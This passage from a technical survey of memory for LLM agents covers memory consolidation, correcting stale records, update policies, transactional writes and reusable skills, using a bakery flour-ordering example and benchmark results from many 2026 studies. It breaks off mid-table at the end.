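Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Is this machine playing?* that notes can carry an ability from one session to the next. They put coding agents on a simulated island with hills, blocks, a ring and a rock, and encouraged them to explore without giving them a task. Thirteen agents using Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there. The software cleared the context every hour but kept the agents' files, including an episodic file for events and a semantic file for beliefs and techniques.

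Each agent then had an hour for each of several set tasks, as did 13 agents with empty memory files. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the agents that started with empty files.

Cloos and colleagues then deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. The model and the rest of the files stayed the same, so the ability depended on the deleted text.

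Another agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers became taller after Cloos and colleagues deleted this belief. A false note can persist because an agent that trusts it has no reason to test it again.

An agent's memories stay valid longer on the island than they would in a bakery. The software returned the objects to their starting places every hour, and the physics never changed, so a technique that worked once kept working. The agents' files grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything. A bakery's agent that never revised its files would keep the instruction to use Mill A even after it was out of date.

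### Who decides what to write

Fixed rules, a model that follows a prompt, or a model trained for the purpose can determine what to store. MemGPT combines the first two. A rule copies every message to recall storage, while the model chooses what goes into the working context and archival storage. Because of that rule, the order of 20 March was still available after the model had failed to save it.

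A model can learn through training what is worth keeping, instead of relying on its designer's guesses. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several actions, a program scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-Mem*, trained a small model with 4 billion weights to manage four stores: a user profile, events, facts and procedures. After each session, the model decides for each store whether to add or change an entry, and for most stores it can also choose to do neither.

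Earlier systems such as Memory-R1 reward the memory manager when another model can use the memory to answer questions. The manager therefore gets little or no reward for storing details that the training questions don't cover. CMI-Mem adds a reward for new information. CMI stands for conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another beyond what is already known.

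The program estimates this from embeddings. It takes the embedding of the session and that of the proposed note, and subtracts from each the part that related stored memories can account for. This leaves $\mathbf{r}_C$ for the session and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}}$ for the note. The score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero:

$$\hat{r}^{\text{CMI}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{r}_C \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{new}}}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_C \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{new}} \rVert}\right).$$

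When the manager replaces an entry, the program subtracts the old entry's score from the new one's. A further step favours moderate scores, and the final reward is a weighted average of the result and the share of questions answered correctly.

The new term doesn't measure whether a note is true. A note that the bakery switches mills on 17 March would have almost the same embedding as one with the correct date, 24 March. Only a question about the date would expose the mistake.

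Wang and colleagues compared prompted and trained managers on three sets of questions, with these scores:

| Memory manager | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, prompted | 51.6 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, prompted to use CMI-Mem's stores | 72.4 | 82.5 | 49.1 |
| Memory-R1, trained, 4 billion weights | 62.7 | 60.8 | 42.3 |
| MemBuilder, trained, 4 billion weights | 68.1 | 56.5 | 35.1 |
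| CMI-Mem, trained, 4 billion weights | 72.1 | 67.0 | 46.2 |

Training on both questions and new information raised the small model's LongMemEval score from 53.3% to 67.0%. Training on questions alone raised it to 56.5%, and training on new information alone lowered it to 45.0%. The much larger Qwen3.7-Max did better than the trained model with only a prompt, by 15.5 points on LongMemEval, so the main reason to use the trained model is that it costs less to run.

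An 8-billion-parameter version of CMI-Mem did beat every prompted manager on MemoryAgentBench, scoring 56.7, but Wang and colleagues didn't run it on the other two tests. Qwen3.7-Max also supplied the question reward during training and judged the final answers, which may favour CMI-Mem over the prompted managers. All three tests consist mostly of questions, so they show little about whether an agent with a trained memory keeps its commitments.

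### How self-managed memory fails

The model may fail to save a fact. One of the island agents never recorded how to combine jumping with moving, and it never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. The other twelve all recorded the technique. The files can't show whether the agent discovered it without writing it down or never discovered it, but a complete event log would.

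A model may also fail to search for information it has stored. Packer and colleagues asked MemGPT to open a new conversation with someone it had talked to before, and scored how closely the opening matched that person's profile. It scored 0.820 with only the working context but 0.749 with only recall storage, because it generally didn't search that storage before speaking. In a test on Wikipedia articles, it did search, but it often stopped before reaching the right page of results and sometimes asked the user to narrow the question.

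When a timer starts the bakery's session on 27 March, the model has little reason to search its memory, just as when a session opens with a greeting. The change of mills should therefore be in the part of memory that is always in the prompt.

Summaries lose details and accumulate mistakes, because each new one builds on the last. If every rewriting kept a given detail with probability 0.9, the chance that it survived ten rewritings would be $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Invented details can also carry over from one summary to the next. AAIF's *Agent memory* points out that a mistaken conclusion can outlast the material it came from, leaving nothing in the prompt to check it against. MemGPT's recall storage still has the original messages, but the model won't look for them unless it treats the summary as possibly wrong. Systems that rewrite memory between sessions have the same problem on a larger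 scale.

An agent may fail to act on a fact even when it is in the prompt. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. The bakery's agent could likewise read that Mill B is now the supplier and still repeat last week's order to Mill A. An ordinary program can catch that mistake before the order goes out by comparing the mill in the order with the supplier on record for that date.

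## Consolidating memories between sessions

An agent that takes notes while it works writes each one considering only the current session. After a few weeks, the notes overlap and some are out of date. Many systems therefore run a consolidation process between sessions, in which a model reads the accumulated notes, and often the transcripts behind them, and rewrites the notes into fewer or more general ones. Smallville's characters used an earlier, similar method called reflection, which added conclusions but didn't rewrite existing memories.

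The bakery has four reasons to consolidate its agent's memories. By April the agent may have noted on several Fridays that the bakery needs 20 kg of flour, and these duplicates crowd other records out of the search results. Notes that load automatically use tokens in every session, so shortening them once reduces the cost of every later session. Some patterns show only across sessions. If the mill's site rejected the first attempt at an order every week, each session's record would show only one failure. Some statements also become outdated even though no later message contradicts them. For example, "The bakery will switch to Mill B next week" was true on 17 March but is misleading on 8 April.

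### OpenAI's dreaming

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. The model added to the list only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that this left out anything that hadn't been flagged, and that the entries became outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes memories from a user's past chats without being asked. The first version wasn't good enough to replace the saved list, so OpenAI used it as a supplement.

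OpenAI announced a new version of ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026, with dreaming as its foundation. The system writes a prose profile of the user under headings such as work and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

OpenAI tests whether the memory carries forward what a user has said once, follows preferences and constraints such as a vegetarian diet, and stays current as time passes. According to The Decoder, the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. OpenAI designed these tests itself and ran them on the memory that paying subscribers get. The scores don't cover the free version, which OpenAI made practical by cutting the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a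 factor of about five.

In OpenAI's example of staying current, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But the calendar shows only that July has passed, and the user may have cancelled. A similar rewrite could turn "the agent orders flour every Friday" into "the agent ordered flour on 3 April", even though that was Good Friday and no order went out. Describing an event as planned is safer until some record confirms that it happened.

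Users can read and correct a summary of the memories dreaming has stored, but they may not see an error in a detail the summary leaves out.

### Anthropic's dreaming and its version history

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process of the same name in May 2026, for developers who run agents on the company's platform. It looks for patterns that a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes or preferences that a whole team shares. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for the feature, which is still a research preview, sets out the steps:

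1. The developer selects a memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions, and can add instructions about what to focus on or leave unchanged.
2. The service copies the store. Claude reads the old notes and the transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights.
3. After some minutes or hours the developer receives a second store, and can attach it to future sessions or discard it. The original store stays as it was.

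Replacing an entry with the latest value has the same drawback as storing only the current supplier, because the new store may no longer show who supplied the order of 20 March. The old store and the transcripts would still contain the answer, but an agent with access only to the new store couldn't find it. The developer could guard against this by instructing Claude to keep dated histories.

Anthropic also keeps a history within each store. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that memories are files and that an audit log records which agent and session made each change. Developers can restore an earlier version or redact content from the history. Anthropic's reference page *Versions de mémoire* lists four possible sources of a change: a session, a user, a service account or an API key. The log records the source when the change is made and never updates it, so an entry can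 outlast the account or session it identifies. Knowing which session wrote a note narrows the search for its source, but someone still has to find the message the note was based on.

Anthropic publishes customer results that the companies reported themselves. Harvey, which uses the agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests with dreaming. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so Harvey's agents started at no more than about 17%. Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors and Wisedocs 30% faster document verification, but both figures are for managed memory in general. None of the three results comes with a task count or a description of the comparison.

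### What a rewrite saves and what it gets wrong

When space is short, rewriting memory works far better than dropping old text. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, at 130,000 tokens a day, and a memory that could hold 117,000 tokens by the end. With a nightly rewrite, the agent answered 76% of the questions correctly after the tenth night. When the program kept only the most recent messages that fitted, the agent answered 14% correctly, and none of the questions that needed facts from several sessions. Zou didn't test a searchable archive of all ten days, which would have been a stronger comparison. The rewrite also immediately lowered accuracy by 8 points between the evening, when the agent could still read the day's transcript, and the next morning, when it had only its memory.

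Zou then altered some of the transcripts before the nightly rewrite. The model kept stray passages of *Moby-Dick* out of memory, but it stored plausible wrong details as facts. The wrong mill's name in the bakery example is a detail of this kind. When 40% of messages were altered to include plausible errors, final recall fell to 60%. On questions where the transcript contained both correct and wrong copies of the answer, the agent answered 40% correctly, compared with 75% after clean rewrites.

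Models also introduce errors when the source text is correct. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) distinguish between omission, which drops important information, corruption, which distorts it, and hallucination, which adds unsupported information. The system MEM1 read a list of writers in 17th-century Paris followed by a list for the 18th century, and stored Voltaire under the 17th. It also read that none of a church's mosaics survived, but stored a description of them covering the walls. Another system, MemAgent, mistook sample commands for actions a user had taken.

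To reduce such errors, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion weights to manage memory. A second model scores each update on whether it covers the new information, preserves valid old entries and adds only what the sources support. Besides rewarding high scores, the training compares the best and worst of eight attempts at the same update. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting updates on 463 test cases. The last column below follows from the reductions that Yang and colleagues report:

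| Updates with a major error | TrustMem | Best other system for that error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.08% | about 13.5% |
| Corruption | 0.14% | about 0.67% |
| Hallucination | 0.01% | about 0.02% |

If omissions are independent, even the lower omission rate gives a 57% chance of at least one omission in ten updates. The table may also overstate TrustMem's performance, because the judge looked for the same faults that the training penalised. On HaluMem, a separate test, TrustMem omitted 48.6% of the updates to existing memories, compared with 52.3% for Zep and 74.0% for Mem0.

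### Rewriting the same notes again and again

Notes that a model repeatedly rewrites can accumulate errors, as MemGPT's summaries do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They had the model write lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the solutions, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% after ten rounds.

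Coding agents with full control of their own memory showed a similar pattern over 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of four models to finish above its starting accuracy.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

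| What the model may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| No notes; keep the raw attempts | 76.6% |

The table suggests that showing the model its old notes does more damage than rewriting notes in place, which they call the most damaging step. Banning in-place rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes gained another 20. Early mistakes apparently do much of their harm by influencing what the model writes next. These notes were general lessons for puzzles, so the percentages don't apply to a record of flour orders, but a bakery's notes would go through the same cycle.

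Long sessions make even the first rewrite less reliable. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) joined chat sessions into longer ones. Mem0 then stored fewer memories, with less text in total, and its answers got worse. Building memories also uses many tokens. For a 100,000-token conversation, the models processed about 2 times that number as input with Mem0, 13 times with EverMemOS and 21 times with another system, A-Mem.

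### Mnemon's case for keeping the raw records

Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, argues that a system should never replace its records with a rewritten version. Let $H$ be the history, $M$ the recent conversation including the question, and $Y$ what the answer should contain. Let $\phi$ be any rewriting done before the question arrives. Then

$$I(Y; M, \phi(H)) \le I(Y; M, H),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The rewritten history $\phi(H)$ is computed from $H$ alone, so it can't contain anything about the answer that $H$ lacks, and it may have lost something, such as who supplied the order of 20 March.

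The inequality concerns what is available in principle, but a model can read only a small part of a long history, and a good rewrite may make the right part easier to find. Mnemon therefore keeps the conversation as short dated records and builds an index alongside them. A background job reads the records once and writes timelines of topics, dated histories of values that change, and standing instructions. Each item links to the records it came from. To save money, the job reads only the first 240 characters of each assistant message. It may therefore miss details, but a search can still find them in the records.

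Mnemon keeps raw records of conversations. When a question arrives, a language model writes several searches, and a smaller model judges which results the answer needs and which are out of date. Mnemon scored 91.7% on LoCoMo, compared with 88.8% for MemOS, the best of 14 other systems in a public comparison. But MemOS, which organises conversations into memory units when it stores them, scored 89.2% on LongMemEval to Mnemon's 83.8%, so keeping raw records doesn't guarantee better answers. Mnemon also came tenth of 12 on BEAM-100K, whose tasks include following instructions and summarising whole conversations.

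Wang removed the index to measure what consolidation contributes. With GPT-4.1-mini answering, this lowered scores by 2.5 points on LoCoMo, 4.4 on LongMemEval and 6.2 on BEAM-100K. The index helped most with questions whose wording doesn't point to the evidence, such as those about a value that has changed. On HaluMem, the index improved scores from only one of the two models that graded the answers. It raised the cost per question by 17% to 37%. Keeping everything also preserves private details that a rewrite might have dropped, and a deletion has to cover both the records and the index.

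### When, where and with whose approval

Writing to a new copy of the memory store, as Anthropic does, lets a developer reject a bad rewrite, but errors can still accumulate if each new store becomes the input to the next consolidation. Going back to the raw records each time avoids that, but takes longer as the history grows. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes a compromise in which each memory links to its source sessions. The consolidating model can consult those sessions, but the agent doesn't search them while it works.

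An immediate rewrite makes new information available to the next session, whereas a scheduled one can draw on many sessions at once. Zhang and colleagues' results support waiting, but the program then needs another way to find recent information, since a monthly rewrite would come too late for the change of mills. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) proposes holding new memories in a separate buffer and moving them to long-term storage only after checking them for accuracy, duplication and importance.

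A consolidating model can also condense some kinds of content more than others. *Use and Disuse* (2026) prompts the model to retell its past actions in less detail each time, but never to shorten knowledge it has already extracted. The order of 20 March would survive only if the model had classed it as knowledge. Otherwise it might shrink to "the agent kept the bakery supplied with flour".

Human review is most useful before a memory store goes into service. But a reviewer who sees only the finished notes can't tell what is missing, and may not be able to tell a plausible error from a fact.

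### The bakery's sessions, consolidated twice

Suppose that on the evening of 20 March a program consolidates three sessions: the instruction of 3 March, the message of 17 March and the order of 20 March. A good result, with the identifiers of the source events in brackets, might be:

```
Standing order:  20 kg of flour every Friday.            [evt_0004]
Supplier:        Mill A from 3 to 23 March 2026.         [evt_0004, evt_0297]
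                 Mill B from 24 March 2026.              [evt_0297]
Reason:          Mill A is closing.                      [evt_0297]
Mill A's price:  Rose on 10 March 2026. The agent
                 learned of this on 17 March.            [evt_0297]
Order:           20 March 2026, 20 kg from Mill A,
                 confirmation A-5521.                    [evt_0314, evt_0315]
```

These notes need no new tense on 24 March, because they contain dates in place of "now" and "next week". A bad result is shorter and reads more smoothly:

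```
The bakery buys its flour from Mill B. It switched on 17 March
because Mill A had raised its price. The latest order, for 20 kg,
went out on 20 March.            [evt_0004, evt_0297, evt_0314]
```

On 8 April, this version gives the correct current supplier. It also wrongly implies that Mill B supplied the 20 March order, an error that a test covering only the current supplier would miss.

A reader can find the error by following the pointers. Event 0297 is the message of 17 March, which gives 24 March as the date of the switch and the mill's closure as the reason. Event 0314 is the order, and its payload lists Mill A. An ordinary program could catch the wrong mill by looking up the supplier for 20 March in the notes and comparing it with the payload, but a person or a model would have to read the message to check the reason.

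Pointers help less with omissions. The bad version leaves out the date of the price rise, so it has no pointer for that date. A program can list the log entries that no note cites, but event 0297 wouldn't be on that list, because the bad version cites it for the switch. To find the missing date, a checker has to start from the message of 17 March and look for each of its facts in the notes.

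## Correcting and retiring records that are no longer true

The program can postpone consolidation until a quiet period, but when a message brings a new fact, it has to decide promptly what to do with existing records. A change of supplier, for example, may affect the next order.

### Replace, narrow, suspend or leave alone

A later event can replace an earlier record, narrow the cases it covers, suspend it temporarily, or only seem to contradict it. The last row below is an invented example of narrowing, because the bakery has had no real one.

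| Event | Effect on the earlier record | Right update |
|---|---|---|
| Mill A's price rise | Replaces the old price from 10 March | End the old price on that date, and note that the agent learned of the rise on 17 March |
| Switch to Mill B | Replaces Mill A from 24 March | Keep Mill A in force until then |
| Good Friday, 3 April | Suspends the weekly order once | Skip one order and keep the instruction |
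| Order to Mill A on 20 March | Only seems to contradict the message of 17 March | Add the order and change nothing else |
| The owner asks for rye flour from Mill C | Narrows the Mill B instruction to other flour | Add that condition to the instruction |

A program that treated all of these as replacements would cancel the standing order on Good Friday and leave the bakery without flour a week later. It would also buy all the flour from Mill C after the request for rye.

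Existing memory systems handle these cases unevenly. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, simulated 12 users with about 52 sessions each. Their questions covered real changes, such as a new job, and preferences that depend on conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. They also covered fixed facts, such as a birthplace, that a later statement falsely contradicted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

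| System | Real change | Conditional preference | False contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7 | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 24.3 | 41.7 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 84.4 | 22.2 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 84.5 | 43.8 |
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 76.7 | 19.4 |

LangMem did best on real changes and worst on conditional preferences, as expected of a system that treats a second preference as a replacement for the first. False contradictions were hardest on average. The benchmark counts the first statement as true, but a real user who later gives a different birthplace may be correcting a mistake, so it is often sensible to ask which is right.

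### Five update policies

On 17 March, the bakery's program could follow any of these policies:

| Policy | What the program does | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Append only | Adds the Mill B instruction and leaves the old one unchanged | The model may follow the old one |
| Keep the latest entry | Overwrites Mill A with Mill B | The 20 March order goes to the wrong mill, and the history is lost |
| Close the validity interval | Ends Mill A's period on 24 March and starts Mill B's | A wrong date looks as certain as a right one |
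| Retire the old record but keep its history | Moves the Mill A instruction to an archive that ordinary searches skip | If this happens on the 17th, the 20 March order has no supplier |
| Ask the owner | Holds the change until the owner confirms it | A timer may start an order before the owner replies |

Closing the interval works best for the change of mills because the message gives a date. Retiring a record makes sense when it has stopped working for no known reason, but this keeps the old text, so it doesn't satisfy a request to delete personal data. Asking the user is worth the interruption when two equally reliable sources disagree.

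Append-only storage loses nothing, but a model may still give an outdated answer even when it can tell which record is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving two small models a question and four numbered statements, which always included the newest relevant one. The prompt explained that higher numbers were newer. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact reduced accuracy on 74 questions from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 new errors gave the outdated answer.

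Many of the outdated statements were true in the real world, and their replacements were invented. One pair first named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then Thomas Kyd. The models' training may therefore have favoured the old answers, which wouldn't happen with facts about two obscure mills. Even so, a program that has marked an instruction as expired gains nothing by showing it to the model as current.

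### When memory is worse than none

A stale record, one that was once true and no longer is, can even leave an agent worse off than having no memory. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, showed this with a simulated agent that chose tools for 160 tasks, in four phases of 40. The tasks looked similar throughout, but in the third phase, called full reversal, the tool that had worked before no longer did. Nothing announced the change. A fixed program chose the tools, with no language model involved, so differences in the results came from the memory. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version with real data files. These are the success rates in full reversal, averaged over 50 runs:

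| Memory | Simulated tasks | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Keep the latest entry | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA, which retires stale records | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Memory made the program less accurate by repeatedly steering it to the old tool, while the program's default choices were right about 31% of the time. Keeping the latest entry didn't help because this version stored only successes, so when the old tool failed, its earlier success remained the latest entry.

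TEPA gives each record a key that identifies its subject, such as a type of task. It counts the outcomes that support the record, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates the chance that the record still holds as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA retires a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 over at least three outcomes. The second rule lets TEPA adapt quickly. A record with ten past successes would need 25 failures to bring $q$ below 0.3, but if the recent window held three outcomes, two failures would be enough to retire it. TEPA archives retired records and can reactivate them if they start working again.

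If the bakery's agent had to learn from failures, each failed order could mean a week without flour. The bakery's owner announces changes, which is closer to another test in the paper, where the facts were stated directly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered the questions. In that test, keeping the latest entry and TEPA both scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for append-only memory.

TEPA also depends on correct keys. If the program filed one instruction under "flour supplier" and the other under "Friday order", it would never compare them. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success in full reversal fell to 0.777. On a history of 262,000 tokens, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35%. In a test of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out records before using them avoided the harm but did no better overall than using no memory.

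### StateMemBench

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateMemBench, which separates outdated answers from other mistakes. It has 190 short scenarios, each with about 165 turns and one question, and 44 long ones, each with about 600 turns and three questions. The scenarios cover research projects, shopping and personal finance.

Each scenario starts as a list of events, such as a new rule, a changed value or a temporary exception. A program replays the events to compute the correct answer. It also runs naive strategies, such as trusting the value that comes up most often, to find a tempting wrong answer. A language model then turns the events into conversations. The agent answers in free text, and a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labels each answer as the current value, the tempting wrong one (usually out of date) or something else. Some scenarios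 instead test whether the agent wrongly discards a decision that still stands.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Memory | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 13.2 | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| Keyword search | 10.5 | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| Embedding search | 16.8 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
| Mem0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| A-Mem | 15.8 | 25.8 | 19.9 |
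| StateMem | 41.1 | 29.5 | 36.3 |

Mem0 and A-Mem did no better than plain embedding search. With the full history in the prompt, the model still gave the tempting wrong answer 64% of the time, and the best full-context result, from GPT-5.4 nano, was 27.7%. Lack of space can't explain the low scores, because a short scenario has only about 3,000 tokens. The scenarios were designed to defeat naive strategies, so these rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

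In StateMem, the researchers' own system, a model extracts facts from each turn, links each fact to those it depends on, and marks any that the turn has replaced. An ordinary program then follows the links and flags every dependent fact for rechecking. If the bakery's flour budget depends on the mill's price, the program flags the budget when the price changes. Marking replaced facts helped most, raising accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%. Following the links brought no overall gain, since StateMem scored 37.3% without this step. In the long scenarios, this step also led the model to doubt decisions that were still valid. Fan and colleagues treat StateMem's lead as an upper bound, because its design mirrors the strategies they used to build the traps.

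When the whole transcript fitted in the context window, it worked even better to prompt the model to list the history of each relevant value in order and then apply rules such as "later replaces earlier". On 60 scenarios, this raised Mem0's score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 28.3% to 71.7%. A control prompt asking for general notes of the same length reached 56.7%, so about a third of the gain came from tracing the values. For the bakery's first few months, reading the whole log this way may be more reliable than any of these memory systems.

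### Changes that nobody announces

A new message can make a stored record out of date without referring to it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg, which suspends the cycling. The paper has 400 such cases, each with three queries. For the cyclist, these would be a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request for a bike maintenance plan, which assumes they do, and a request for a commuting plan with no mention of cycling or the leg.

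The best existing model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, scored 68.0% using GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model that scored 8.7% on its own. In the table, a direct change concerns the same attribute as the old record, such as a home address, while an indirect change affects the old record through something else, as the injury does.

| System and type of change | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Request for a plan |
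|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| CUPMem, direct | 91.0% | 78.0% | 32.0% |
| CUPMem, indirect | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% |

When new information arrives, CUPMem checks related records and keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks its current value as unknown. This makes it much better at rejecting false assumptions, but it still often fails to use the new fact when planning.

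LightMem, another memory system, found the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact but still got 99% of those wrong, so retrieval wasn't the main obstacle. When it stored new evidence, the old record was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old records for updating.

Some of the benchmark's cases encourage agents to infer too much. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a dry heatwave, and the benchmark counts this as evidence of a move. The user might be on holiday, so an agent should ask before it changes an address.

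### Updating several records together

The change of mills affects several records: the end of Mill A's period, the start of Mill B's, and the website where the agent places orders. If the program crashes after the first write, the bakery has no recorded supplier from 24 March. A transaction prevents this by grouping the writes so that they all take effect or none do.

A database transaction can save an update in full even when the update is wrong. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves a list of the current version of every record before an update, and restores the whole list if a check later finds a fault. In the hardest test, with 64 current records and faults affecting 16, this worked in all 272 runs. Undoing only the record that the program had meant to change failed in all 136 runs where the update was incomplete or the records disagreed with the event history. The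 method needs another program to detect the fault, and Cui and colleagues didn't test repeated or simultaneous faults.

MemTxn also rejects a new value unless its words appear in the same order in the cited source. In a test, this check accepted all 60 correct values and rejected all 179 altered ones. It would still accept "Mill A from 24 March" if the source said "Mill A is closing, so buy from Mill B from 24 March", because the words appear in that order.

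Two processes can also interfere with each other. Suppose a consolidation job reads the notes on the morning of 17 March, the owner's message arrives at noon, and the job then saves "supplier: Mill A" with no end date. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by holding each write as a draft and cancelling it if a conflicting record has arrived since the process read the store. It lets values for separate periods coexist and refers conflicts between equally trusted sources to the user. It also blocks irreversible actions, such as sending an order, while certain drafts are pending.

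If a record turns out to be wrong, MemTX withdraws the beliefs derived from it and sets aside affected summaries for rebuilding. It can find only the derivations that the program recorded, and it can't take back an order that has already been placed. In 90 scenarios, MemTX beat eight other methods on four of the five models tested and tied with the best of them on the strongest model. Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios around the failures that MemTX addresses, so independent tests might show a smaller lead.

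### Handling a new fact

A program can do more with a claim than accept or discard it. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, trained a model to add a claim, revise an old record, ignore a repetition, reject a false claim or hold an unconfirmed one for later. The model did better than five adapted memory systems, but only 66.4% of its updates left the memory exactly right, and 25.3% of the records it accepted as fact should not have been accepted. The procedure below therefore ends with a test of the memory store.

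| Step | For the message of 17 March | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the message and extract each claim with its source and dates | The switch starts on 24 March | A claim has no source, or takes the message's date as its start |
| 2. Find records on the same subject and those that depend on them | Mill A's instruction and price, and the ordering site | A later search finds two current suppliers |
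| 3. Decide whether each claim adds to, repeats, replaces, narrows or suspends a record | Mill B replaces Mill A from the 24th | A single exception has ended a standing instruction |
| 4. Hold doubtful claims and ask | The owner sent the message, so no question is needed | An unconfirmed claim appears in a prompt as fact |
| 5. Save the related changes in one transaction | Both periods and the site change together | Some date has no supplier |
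| 6. Query the store for dates before and after the change | Mill A on 20 March, Mill B on 27 March | Either answer is wrong |

The agent needs a separate test, because it can act wrongly even when the memory store is correct. A developer can copy the system, connect it to a mock ordering site, set the date to 27 March and ask for "the usual order from Mill A". The agent should point out that the supplier has changed before it orders anything.

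## Turning past runs into reusable procedures

By 27 March the bakery's agent has ordered flour three times, and its log holds every step. If a program copies the log of one order into the prompt, the model has to work out which steps mattered, which were incidental to that week, and what to do differently today. A procedure stores the result of that work as instructions for when to act, what to do and how to tell whether it succeeded.

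Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, compare episodic memories to history books that the agent has to consult and interpret each time. They propose using skills instead. A skill is a procedure packaged for an agent to load, with an activation condition, a list of steps and a termination condition. One example starts when a task begins and no feedback is available, has the model make the exploratory move that most reduces its uncertainty, and ends when feedback arrives, whether or not the move was good. An ordering procedure also needs a test of success, such as a confirmation from the right mill.

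### From Voyager to Agent Workflow Memory

Voyager (2023), a Minecraft agent, keeps its procedures as code. When a program it has written works in the game, the agent adds it to a library, where later programs can call it. Reflexion (2023) writes lessons for its next attempt at the same task, while ExpeL compares successes and failures across many tasks to draw lessons for new ones. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) turns successful runs, mainly on websites, into lists of steps with placeholders for details such as a product's name. Huang and colleagues describe a more recent move towards storing skills as readable text with version histories, which different agents and models can share.

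### What ReasoningBank and Memp learn from failure

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies instead of lists of steps. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and an explanation. After a task, a model judges whether the run succeeded, without access to the correct answer. It then writes several entries, which describe strategies that worked if the run succeeded and give warnings if it failed. Before the next task, the program uses embeddings to find the most similar past tasks and adds their entries to the model's instructions.

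On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, the success rates in percent were:

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
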